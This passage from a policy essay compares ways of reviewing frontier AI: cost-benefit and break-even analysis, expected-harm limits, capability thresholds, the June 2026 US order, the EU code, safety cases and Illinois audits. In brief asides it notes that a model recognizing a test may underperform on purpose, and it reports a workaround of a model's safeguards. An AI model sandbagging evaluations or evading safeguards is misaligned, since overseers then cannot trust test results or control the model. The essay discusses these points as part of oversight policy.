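| Net benefit in money | The cost of a rule, the size of a possible disaster, the rule's effect on its probability, and a money value per life | A gain or loss in dollars | Anything without a price, and who gains or loses |
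| Expected harm against a limit | The number of attempts to do harm, their chance of success, and the damage from each success | An expected yearly loss, above or below the limit | The model's benefits, and whether the harm comes as many small losses or one disaster |
| Capability score against a threshold | Results from tests of one kind of skill | A yes or no | Other skills, who will get the model, and how much harm would follow |

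### Break-even analysis of an AI disaster

A CBA of a rule against AI disasters needs the probability of a disaster with and without the rule. No such disaster has happened, so analysts can't estimate either probability from past cases. Break-even analysis instead calculates how far the rule would have to reduce the probability to be worth its cost:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (deaths × value per life)

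Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and analysts value each life at $13 million, rather than the $10 million in the earlier examples.

| Deaths in the disaster | Value of preventing it | Required cut in yearly probability | The rule must prevent one disaster every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.65 billion | Impossible | 4 months |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 1.5 percentage points | 65 years |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 0.015 points | 6,500 years |
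| 10 million | $130 trillion | 0.0015 points | 65,000 years |

If the rule removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that disaster would otherwise be at least 15%. For a disaster that would kill 10 million, the threshold is 0.015%. Many people who worry about AI would put the chance of such a disaster well above that. But no experiment could distinguish a rule that cuts the yearly probability by 1 in 65,000 from one that does nothing.

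The result therefore depends on the inputs that officials know least about. Changing the value of a life from $13 million to $10 million raises the first threshold only from 1.5 to 2 points, while changing the assumed death toll from 10,000 to 10 million lowers it a thousandfold. An agency that wants the rule can assume a large disaster, while a company that opposes it can assume a small one. Break-even analysis shows which assumptions each side has to defend, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

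### Published estimates of what to spend

Some people argue for preventing catastrophes by appealing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think democratic governments can't base policy on it and don't need to, since standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk.

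Suppose a disaster would kill all 340 million Americans. By a rough calculation, cutting its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 lives on average. At $13 million per life, that benefit is worth $442 billion, not counting people abroad or not yet born.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) works out a spending figure in more detail. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

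Whether to spend anything like that depends on how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's baseline case, there is a single 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Future generations count for nothing. With these assumptions, the best share of GDP to spend each year, x, solves

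eᵏˣ = k × 0.5 × δ × 122 × (1 − x)²

where δ is the risk of extinction and 122 is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The number k describes how well spending works. It equals −10 ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. The left side rises with x because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. The right side falls because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it.

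| Risk of extinction (δ) | Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 0.5% | 50% | 8.3% of GDP |
| 0.2% | 50% | Nothing |
| 1% | 10% | Nothing |

Jones reports the first two results, and the last two follow from the same equation. When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, optimal spending averages above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. Jones also notes that spending nothing can be best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

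The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is probably the weakest input. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 1% is not an alarmist figure. There is no comparable evidence on what a trillion dollars of safety work would achieve. If ξ is below about 15%, the optimal spending on a 1% risk in the model is zero, and nobody knows whether ξ is above or below that threshold.

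Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk. This holds even with probabilities of 1%, which they use to represent the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the 10% is the value of complete safety, because they compare a risky future with one in which the good outcome is certain. Any actual program would remove only part of the risk, so the figure should not be read as a budget for one.

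### The case that the benefits outweigh the risks

The same method can support fewer precautions. The White House began its June 2026 order by refusing to hold back American AI with "overly burdensome regulation", and the benefits lost to regulation do belong in the calculation. Suppose the $2 billion rule also delays medical uses of AI, so that 1,000 more people die each year and its yearly cost rises to $15 billion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by 11.5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

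Jones had earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. For example, a person with 40 years left who cares only about expected length of life would accept up to a one-in-three chance of immediate death in return for 20 more years, but only a 2.4% chance for one more year. Extra income justifies much less risk, because each dollar matters less to someone who is already rich.

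Growiec and Prettner's planner is far more cautious and accepts an immediate, one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. The contrast shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the benefits an analyst assumes. Those benefits are speculative too, so it is inconsistent to count a cure for cancer at full value but leave out a catastrophe because nobody has proved it will happen.

The argument from benefits is also stronger against stopping AI than against testing it, because a month's delay loses only a month of benefits. In the later paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

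Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without a reliable estimate of its probability. They base this on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. The principle gives governments a reason to act, but they can't determine from it alone whether to spend $2 billion or $200 billion.

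### The legal definition of a catastrophe

An expected-harm test compares the likely damage with a limit and leaves out the benefits. This is normal in safety engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while general standards for managing organizations also count opportunities. It treats the acceptable level of risk from frontier AI as unresolved.

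California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by a minimum amount of harm. An AI model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds set the size of a catastrophe, but not how likely it must be before a company has to hold a model back.

The two parts of the definition are also not quite equivalent. At $13 million per life, $1 billion equals about 77 deaths, and the laws count a serious injury the same as a death. These simplifications are reasonable in a law that has to be easy to apply, but they make the definition a poor substitute for calculating harm.

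California penalizes a developer for breaking the safety framework that the developer itself published, not for exceeding a limit that applies to everyone. Two companies with equally dangerous models can therefore follow different rules and both comply.

### A proposal for common limits

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard that outsiders could check. Developers now decide for themselves when a model needs extra safeguards, and they describe their thresholds in different terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. A company with a strict threshold may lose business to a less strict competitor, so each has a reason to loosen its own.

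For every kind of attack, the proposal multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The AI's contribution is the difference between the harm with it and the harm without it. In the first example, online account theft, there are 80 million attempts a year without AI. 10% of them succeed, and each success does $10,000 of damage, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, doing another $19.2 billion of damage. The added harm from ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model of April 2026, if any customer can use it.

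The proposal then adjusts the total for how the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it and remove its safeguards | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, over the internet | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with strong safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

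Anterola and colleagues use a reference limit of $1 billion a year, taken from the state laws. To get below it, a developer would have to cut would-be attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release. This framing is useful because an auditor then has to measure how often criminals get past identity checks, instead of accepting that customers are "trusted".

The dollar figures are much weaker. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own starting guesses, as they acknowledge. They chose baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, an outside estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could reasonably be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The state laws also apply their $1 billion to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total. About 73% of that total comes from small frauds and common break-ins that would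 never count as a catastrophe on their own.

Because the total relies on small frauds, it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. In the same calculation, a model that can't complete a simulated break-in of a company network still adds $49.9 billion of harm a year. Even this lower figure is about 50 times the limit, so applying the limit strictly would also bar the weaker model from public release.

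Anterola and colleagues are confident that public release of a model like Mythos Preview exceeds the limit, because $18.25 billion would remain even if defensive AI stopped all the extra small-scale crime. But nearly all of that remainder depends on the assumption that 60% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed, as Mythos Preview's did in simulation. Another calculation in the same paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives 8.4%. With that figure, the remainder falls to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the remainder falls below $0.6 billion, which is within the limit. This combination of assumptions is generous to AI, but it shows that the conclusion is less certain than Anterola and colleagues suggest.

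### Harms without a usable estimate

The method produces no figure for biological weapons, although these could do far more damage than account theft. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to correct bad estimates, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

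Early evidence on what AI adds is also ambiguous. In one controlled exercise, RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's own trials, one model improved experts' written plans by a factor of 1.82 and the next by a factor of 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Experts judged a later model slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and a model that recognizes a test may perform worse on purpose.

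Anterola and colleagues list the evidence that someone would need to collect instead of inventing a number. That is more honest than guessing, but a government that relied only on expected harm would have nothing to compare with its limit, and it could easily mistake the missing number for a low risk.

An expected loss also doesn't distinguish many small losses from a small chance of a huge one. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each cost $1 billion, the same as the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance and police work can deal with the frauds as they happen, while the disaster might destroy the institutions that would respond to it.

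### Scores and thresholds

In a capability test, examiners give the model a task and record whether it succeeds, so they don't have to predict harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues would require extra safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computing. In ten attempts each, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, GPT-5.5 finished twice, and Mythos Preview finished six times.

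Companies' own thresholds led to inconsistent responses. GPT-5.5 met OpenAI's definition of high cyber capability, so OpenAI added safeguards and a program for vetted users. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no formal rule, because Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway.

The result of even such a simple test depends on how it is run. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and passing as harmless. With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. To guard against lucky results, the proposal requires the lower end of a statistical range to be above zero, but with the method it names, a single success is enough to meet this requirement, so it adds nothing. The amount of computing also matters, because models kept improving as testers allowed them more of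 it, with no sign of leveling off, and a determined attacker may use more than the examiners did.

A threshold can also apply to the pace of progress. The main worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal pace for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the normal pace for several months. If "several" means three, both amount to twelve extra months of progress, because (2 − 1) × 12 = (5 − 1) × 3. Anterola and colleagues propose five times the normal pace for at least three months as the common minimum.

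On an index that combines many AI tests, Anthropic's best model gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so the pace was about 2.7 times normal and below the threshold. The calculation takes a minute, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers. The score also reflects only progress made before the new model could contribute.

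Another limitation of capability scores is that they test the model alone, so a model gets the same score however it is released. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model does over 400 times as much harm when anyone can download it as when only vetted customers can use it (see the release table).

### The order of June 2, 2026

The US government chose a capability threshold for its pre-release reviews. The White House order requires security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose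 those partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorize a licensing system. An early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory, and a later draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review. The threshold also determines only which models the government should examine. The order sets no standard for deciding whether a model is safe to release and doesn't specify what should happen if examiners find a serious problem.

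The administration soon went beyond the order. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that once companies have seen what may happen to those that don't cooperate, a program is voluntary in name only. The think tank criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

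A threshold limits drift only if officials have to follow it, and the restriction on Anthropic was not based on any agreed threshold. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent cause was a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. Because the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were worried about safety or punishing the company.

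### A simple test that outsiders cannot check

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework for these reviews. They finished it in August, but the White House had not published it by mid-October. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details. Semafor also cites reports that the framework would cover only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones.

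In October, Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. By then the White House had also signed a separate accord with AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a one-page document in which six companies promise internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on December 3. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. These deadlines concern the companies' own controls, not the government's test.

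The NSA's test compares a score with a threshold, which is about as simple as a review can be, but only a small group can check it. Posner's argument for simple procedures depends on the overseer being able to see the figures. Anterola and colleagues' calculation is much more complicated and relies on many guesses, but they published it, so any reader can see that its total barely distinguishes between models. If the NSA's benchmark had the same fault, the public could not find out.

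There are good reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American agencies consider possible. Semafor's columnist adds that there may be little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In that view, the reviews mainly give the government advance notice of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

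These reasons apply to the test questions, but much less to the rest of the framework. An examination board keeps its questions secret until the exam, but it publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the share of candidates who pass. The government could similarly say what kinds of skill it tests, how many models it has designated and how long the reviews took. It could also publish the rules for choosing trusted partners, which would help answer the complaint that officials might favor their friends.

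People with security clearance could check the secret part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This would take more time and staff, but it would let independent experts check a classified test, as any competent reader can check a published one.

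## How to choose the form of review for frontier AI

The NSA's threshold measures one skill, and crossing it only means officials may look at the model. The EU and several US states instead ask developers to examine several kinds of risk and account for each. These reviews cover more, but they rely heavily on evidence that developers produce about their own models.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look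 for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the procedure. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word, such as "moderate" or "critical". For each of the four fixed risks, the developer also defines levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk, and all of them together, is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

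The code therefore relies on minimum standards, so a model that fails on biological weapons can't make up for it by being good at medicine. But each developer sets its own standards and judges whether it has met them. The European AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives a report that justifies the developer's decision and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. However, the Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, so officials may read the evidence after customers have the model.

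The public sees less than the AI Office does. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* says that developers publish summaries of their reports "as necessary". It also notes that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Office can still object to a developer that follows it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Regulators of nuclear plants, offshore oil and gas installations and railways already require one before they grant a license. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for frontier models. The developer would write the case, an internal or outside reviewer would examine it, and the company's leaders or a regulator would decide.

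A safety case needs a definition of "safe enough". One of the paper's examples is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could confirm this by watching the model, since at that rate such an event would happen once every ten million years on average. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the argument justifies drawing that conclusion from the available tests.

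The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Once it is, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that no well-established methods could yet support these arguments. Mythos Preview's test results showed that it is already hard to argue that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm by hacking.

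Instead of requiring safety cases, the regulator can write specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Rules are public and easy to check, but they go out of date. Safety cases can adapt to a new model, but each needs its own lengthy review, and a bad but persuasive case may pass. Lobbying can affect either approach, since companies can press for weak rules, or a friendly reviewer can give one company's argument the benefit of the doubt. There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do.

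Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases for the riskiest systems and would turn the best practices into rules as the technology becomes familiar. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend a similar path from broad principles to specific rules, with close oversight from the start. Three people worked on both papers, so the second does not independently support the first. The second paper also assumes that regulators with limited expertise are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That may be true, but regulators would still need expertise to notice what a long technical argument has left out.

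### Independent audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied.

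The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted copy.

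The audit covers the developer's procedures. An auditor must say whether the company "substantially complied" with the law and describe any material deviations, but the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company that promises little and keeps its promises can pass. The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

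| Review | Who produces the evidence | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer decides on release; the AI Office checks compliance | Summaries, as necessary |
| Safety case | The developer | The company's leaders or a regulator, after a review | Whatever the company or regulator chooses to publish |
| Illinois audit | The developer, through its records | The auditor judges compliance; the developer decides on release | A summary and a redacted report |

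### Two layers of shirking

When an agency writes a rule, its own staff can shirk, and OIRA checks their work. The result of a model review depends on how well the developer tests the model and how well the government body or auditor then checks that testing.

Suppose careful testing by a developer finds 80% of dangerous abilities and careless testing finds 50%. A reviewer who only reads the developer's report finds 10% of what the developer missed, while one who runs separate tests finds 60%. The table shows the share of dangerous abilities that both the developer and the reviewer miss.

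| | Reviewer only reads the report | Reviewer runs separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests carelessly | 45% | 20% |
| Developer tests carefully | 18% | 8% |

The developer and the reviewer each have a reason to rely on the other, because the work of each helps less when the other does its job well. A developer's care lowers the share missed by 27 percentage points if the reviewer only reads, but by 12 if the reviewer runs good tests. The reviewer's tests lower it by 25 points if the developer is careless, but by 10 if the developer is careful. So even if both want a safe model, each may do less than it would alone.

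The example also assumes that the two sets of tests fail for different reasons. A reviewer that reruns the developer's tests will mostly miss the same things, so the second layer adds little. The EU code partly deals with this by requiring open-ended testing and giving outside evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

A developer also has commercial reasons to cut corners on testing. Suppose careful testing costs $5 million more than minimal testing and delays a launch by two weeks, each worth $20 million in profit. Cutting corners then saves $45 million. In Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A fine of that size would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity from the audit might cost it more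 than the fine. If a reviewer could instead hold the model back for eight weeks, at a cost of $160 million, cutting corners would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught passed about 28%.

Employees can help because they know which tests the company skipped, but someone still has to know which tests were needed. The Illinois law protects staff who report violations, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends such protection together with outside evaluations.

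### What the three testing bodies can check

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian body in the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it early access to their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since done the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The EU AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute have different strengths.

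| | CAISI | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold over developers | Voluntary agreements | Duties under the AI Act | No regulation to enforce |
| Main source of evidence | Its own evaluations | Reports from developers and outside evaluators | Its own evaluations |
| Main strength | Access to other agencies' security experts | Information on the widest range of risks | Staff with experience at leading AI companies |
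| Main weakness | No permanent legal footing | Too few technical staff for the task | Developers can refuse access |

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter described the AI Office's staffing problem in a 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. They praised the Office's staff but said there were few of them, they constantly had urgent deadlines, and nobody had the job of following frontier developments. They wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote that the British institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly.

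Even 100 people might not be enough. The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each released four models a year, 100 staff working 46 weeks would have about 77 weeks of labor for each model, or about 15 weeks for each of the four fixed risks and a fifth category for everything else. But the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will soon qualify. With 300 models a year, the staff would have about three weeks per category.

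The difficulty also varies by risk. All three bodies could in principle repeat a hacking test to see whether the model succeeds. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons need secret information and rare expertise, which in the United States mostly belong to other agencies. There is no agreed way to measure the danger of loss of control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*. Effects on fundamental rights depend largely on who uses the model and for what, so no laboratory can measure them well before release. The AI Office has the broadest list of risks and probably has to accept the most claims without checking them.

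### OpenAI's call for mandatory tests

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for the US government to test the most capable models before their public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. Clear thresholds would determine which later versions need a new evaluation. CAISI would assess a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not stop the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also supports yearly independent audits and wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks.

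This proposal would make testing compulsory without giving officials a veto, and the deadline would protect developers from a slow agency. But as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, the requirement would ensure testing only for as many models as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate. If 20 models qualified in a year and CAISI could finish 12 evaluations on time, eight would be released untested. A company that expected a bad result could also submit its model in a busy month, when CAISI would be more likely to miss the deadline. Congress could reduce that risk by letting CAISI extend the deadline once for a model whose early test results look worrying.

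If a federal law cancels the state laws at once, developers could face less scrutiny than before until CAISI develops its tests and certifies outside assessors, which might take years. The institute suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder notes that compulsory review would favor large, well-funded companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Testing can still be useful, but this is a reason to examine who could afford it. In a later policy statement, OpenAI also asked governments to set shared safety standards for when AI development should slow or stop. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic went further on enforcement, suggesting a system modeled on aviation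 safety in which the government could block or reverse a release. This power would deter careless testing much better, but it would also make a biased or mistaken reviewer more dangerous.

### When another dimension is worth checking

Whether a government should add a dimension to a single-measure review depends on how much harm the extra check would prevent:

expected benefit = p × (1 − t) × v × L

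Here p is the chance that a model has a serious fault on the new dimension, and t is the share of such models that the existing measure would stop anyway. The reviewer would catch a share v of the rest, and each catch would prevent a loss of L. The benefit has to exceed the added decision cost (including delay) plus any harm from false alarms, shirking and drift.

Suppose p is 5%, t is 60%, v is 50% and L is $2 billion. The extra check is then worth $20 million per model. If it costs $3 million in staff time, $8 million in delay and $4 million in false alarms and drift, the total cost is $15 million and the check is worthwhile.

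The first condition is how well the existing measure tracks the new dimension. If a hacking score already stopped 80% of the models that were dangerous in biology, the benefit would fall to $10 million and the check would no longer be worth its cost. Stronger models tend to be stronger at many things, so t may often be high. But developers can remove material on one subject from the training data, and a model's hacking skill then becomes a poor guide to its knowledge of biology. Reviewers should retest this relationship for each generation of models.

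The reviewer's ability to verify the new dimension matters just as much. Halving v to 25% also lowers the benefit to $10 million. A government that can't yet test for loss of control may do more good by paying for better tests than by requiring the developer to add a chapter on it to its report.

Time matters because a model can become obsolete while officials study it. If a company replaces its best model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of that period. A review lasting two years would in effect ban a frontier model, and reviews of new technology can take that long. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car design that didn't meet rules written for cars with human drivers. Officials studied the petition for 15 months before inviting public comments, and they still hadn't decided when the company withdrew it in 2020, more than two years after filing.

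A mistaken release also does less damage if the developer can reverse it. Suppose a faulty model does $100 million of damage a week. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and withdraws it after three weeks limits the damage to $300 million. If anyone can download the model, the damage could continue all year and reach $5.2 billion. The case for checking more dimensions is therefore much stronger for downloadable models. But some harms can't be reversed by withdrawing either kind of model, such as an epidemic that it helped someone start.

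The last condition is how much people can trust the reviewer. Every added dimension gives the reviewer another possible reason to reject a model. If a safe model has a 10% chance of looking doubtful on each of six unrelated dimensions, it has a 47% chance of looking doubtful on at least one. Even an honest reviewer will therefore raise many false alarms, and one who is biased against a model will nearly always find an excuse to reject it.

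This makes it easy to use review against a company that officials dislike. The government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised the suspicion that officials had done so. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks that secret testing could turn into a de facto licensing system. Ball wants CAISI, a civilian agency, to do most of the testing in the open. Written standards, reasons for each decision and the same deadline for every company would also help outsiders spot unequal treatment. These measures can't remove the danger entirely, since officials could choose standards that only one company would fail.

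### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) would delay most AI-specific rules. In comments to the White House science office in late 2025, it argued that governments should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence. A rule made too early can remain in force long after officials discover it was a mistake, so waiting has what economists call option value.

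Suppose a rule is equally likely to bring a net benefit of $200 million or a net loss of $300 million. Enacting it now would lose $50 million on average. If a year's experience would reveal which outcome to expect, the government could wait and enact the rule only if it would bring a net benefit. If the delay reduced that benefit by $30 million, waiting would gain $85 million on average.

The result changes when the greatest danger comes early. If the good rule were worth $2 billion, with $1.5 billion of that in the first year, enacting it now would gain $850 million on average and waiting would gain $250 million. Waiting works best when early mistakes are small and people can learn from them.

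ICLE takes a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as its model. The law delayed safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious accident happened first, but the government still licensed launches and investigated accidents. ICLE credits this policy with helping the industry grow. But space tourists agreed in writing to the risk, and a crash would kill few people. People harmed by an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk, and the first serious AI accident could be very large.

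ICLE also says that safety protocols, disclosures and audits have "little correlation to safety", but it gives no data for this. Its argument about the neglected costs of rules is more convincing. It wants agencies to include an "innovation-impact assessment" in their cost-benefit analyses, with estimates of the effects on new companies, competition and America's technological position. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms, and an ordinary total may not show this. The analysis should also cover, in equal detail, the harms that a rule prevents. The British and EU assessments had much better figures for the costs of regulation than for its benefits.

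### Why a rule and a model need different reviews

The five conditions give different answers for a proposed rule about frontier AI and for a model awaiting release.

| Condition | A rule about frontier AI | A model awaiting release |
|---|---|---|
| One measure tracks the others | Poorly, because compliance costs have prices and most prevented harms do not | Partly, because a more capable model is often riskier in several ways |
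| A reviewer can verify each dimension | Costs fairly well, prevented harms poorly | Hacking fairly well, loss of control and effects on society poorly |
| Time available | Usually months | Days or weeks |
| A mistake is reversible | Slowly, through a new rule, a court or Congress | Quickly if the developer runs the model, hardly at all if anyone can download it |
| Checks on the reviewer | Public comments, OIRA and the courts | Few, especially if the tests are secret |

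An agency writing a rule has time to consider several kinds of impact, and outsiders can challenge the result. Its best option is to combine a cost-benefit analysis with a fixed list of other effects. The monetary total from the cost-benefit analysis is useful for comparing versions of the rule, but it shouldn't determine the choice while most of the benefits have no monetary value assigned to them.

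Examiners reviewing a model have little time and can verify only a few things, so they should concentrate on severe harms that would be hard to reverse, such as help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons. Effects on jobs, discrimination or privacy matter too, but they usually depend on how people use the model, and governments can deal with most of them through general rules and monitoring after release. A developer that plans to let anyone download a model should face a broader review, because monitoring may reveal a problem that nobody can then fix.

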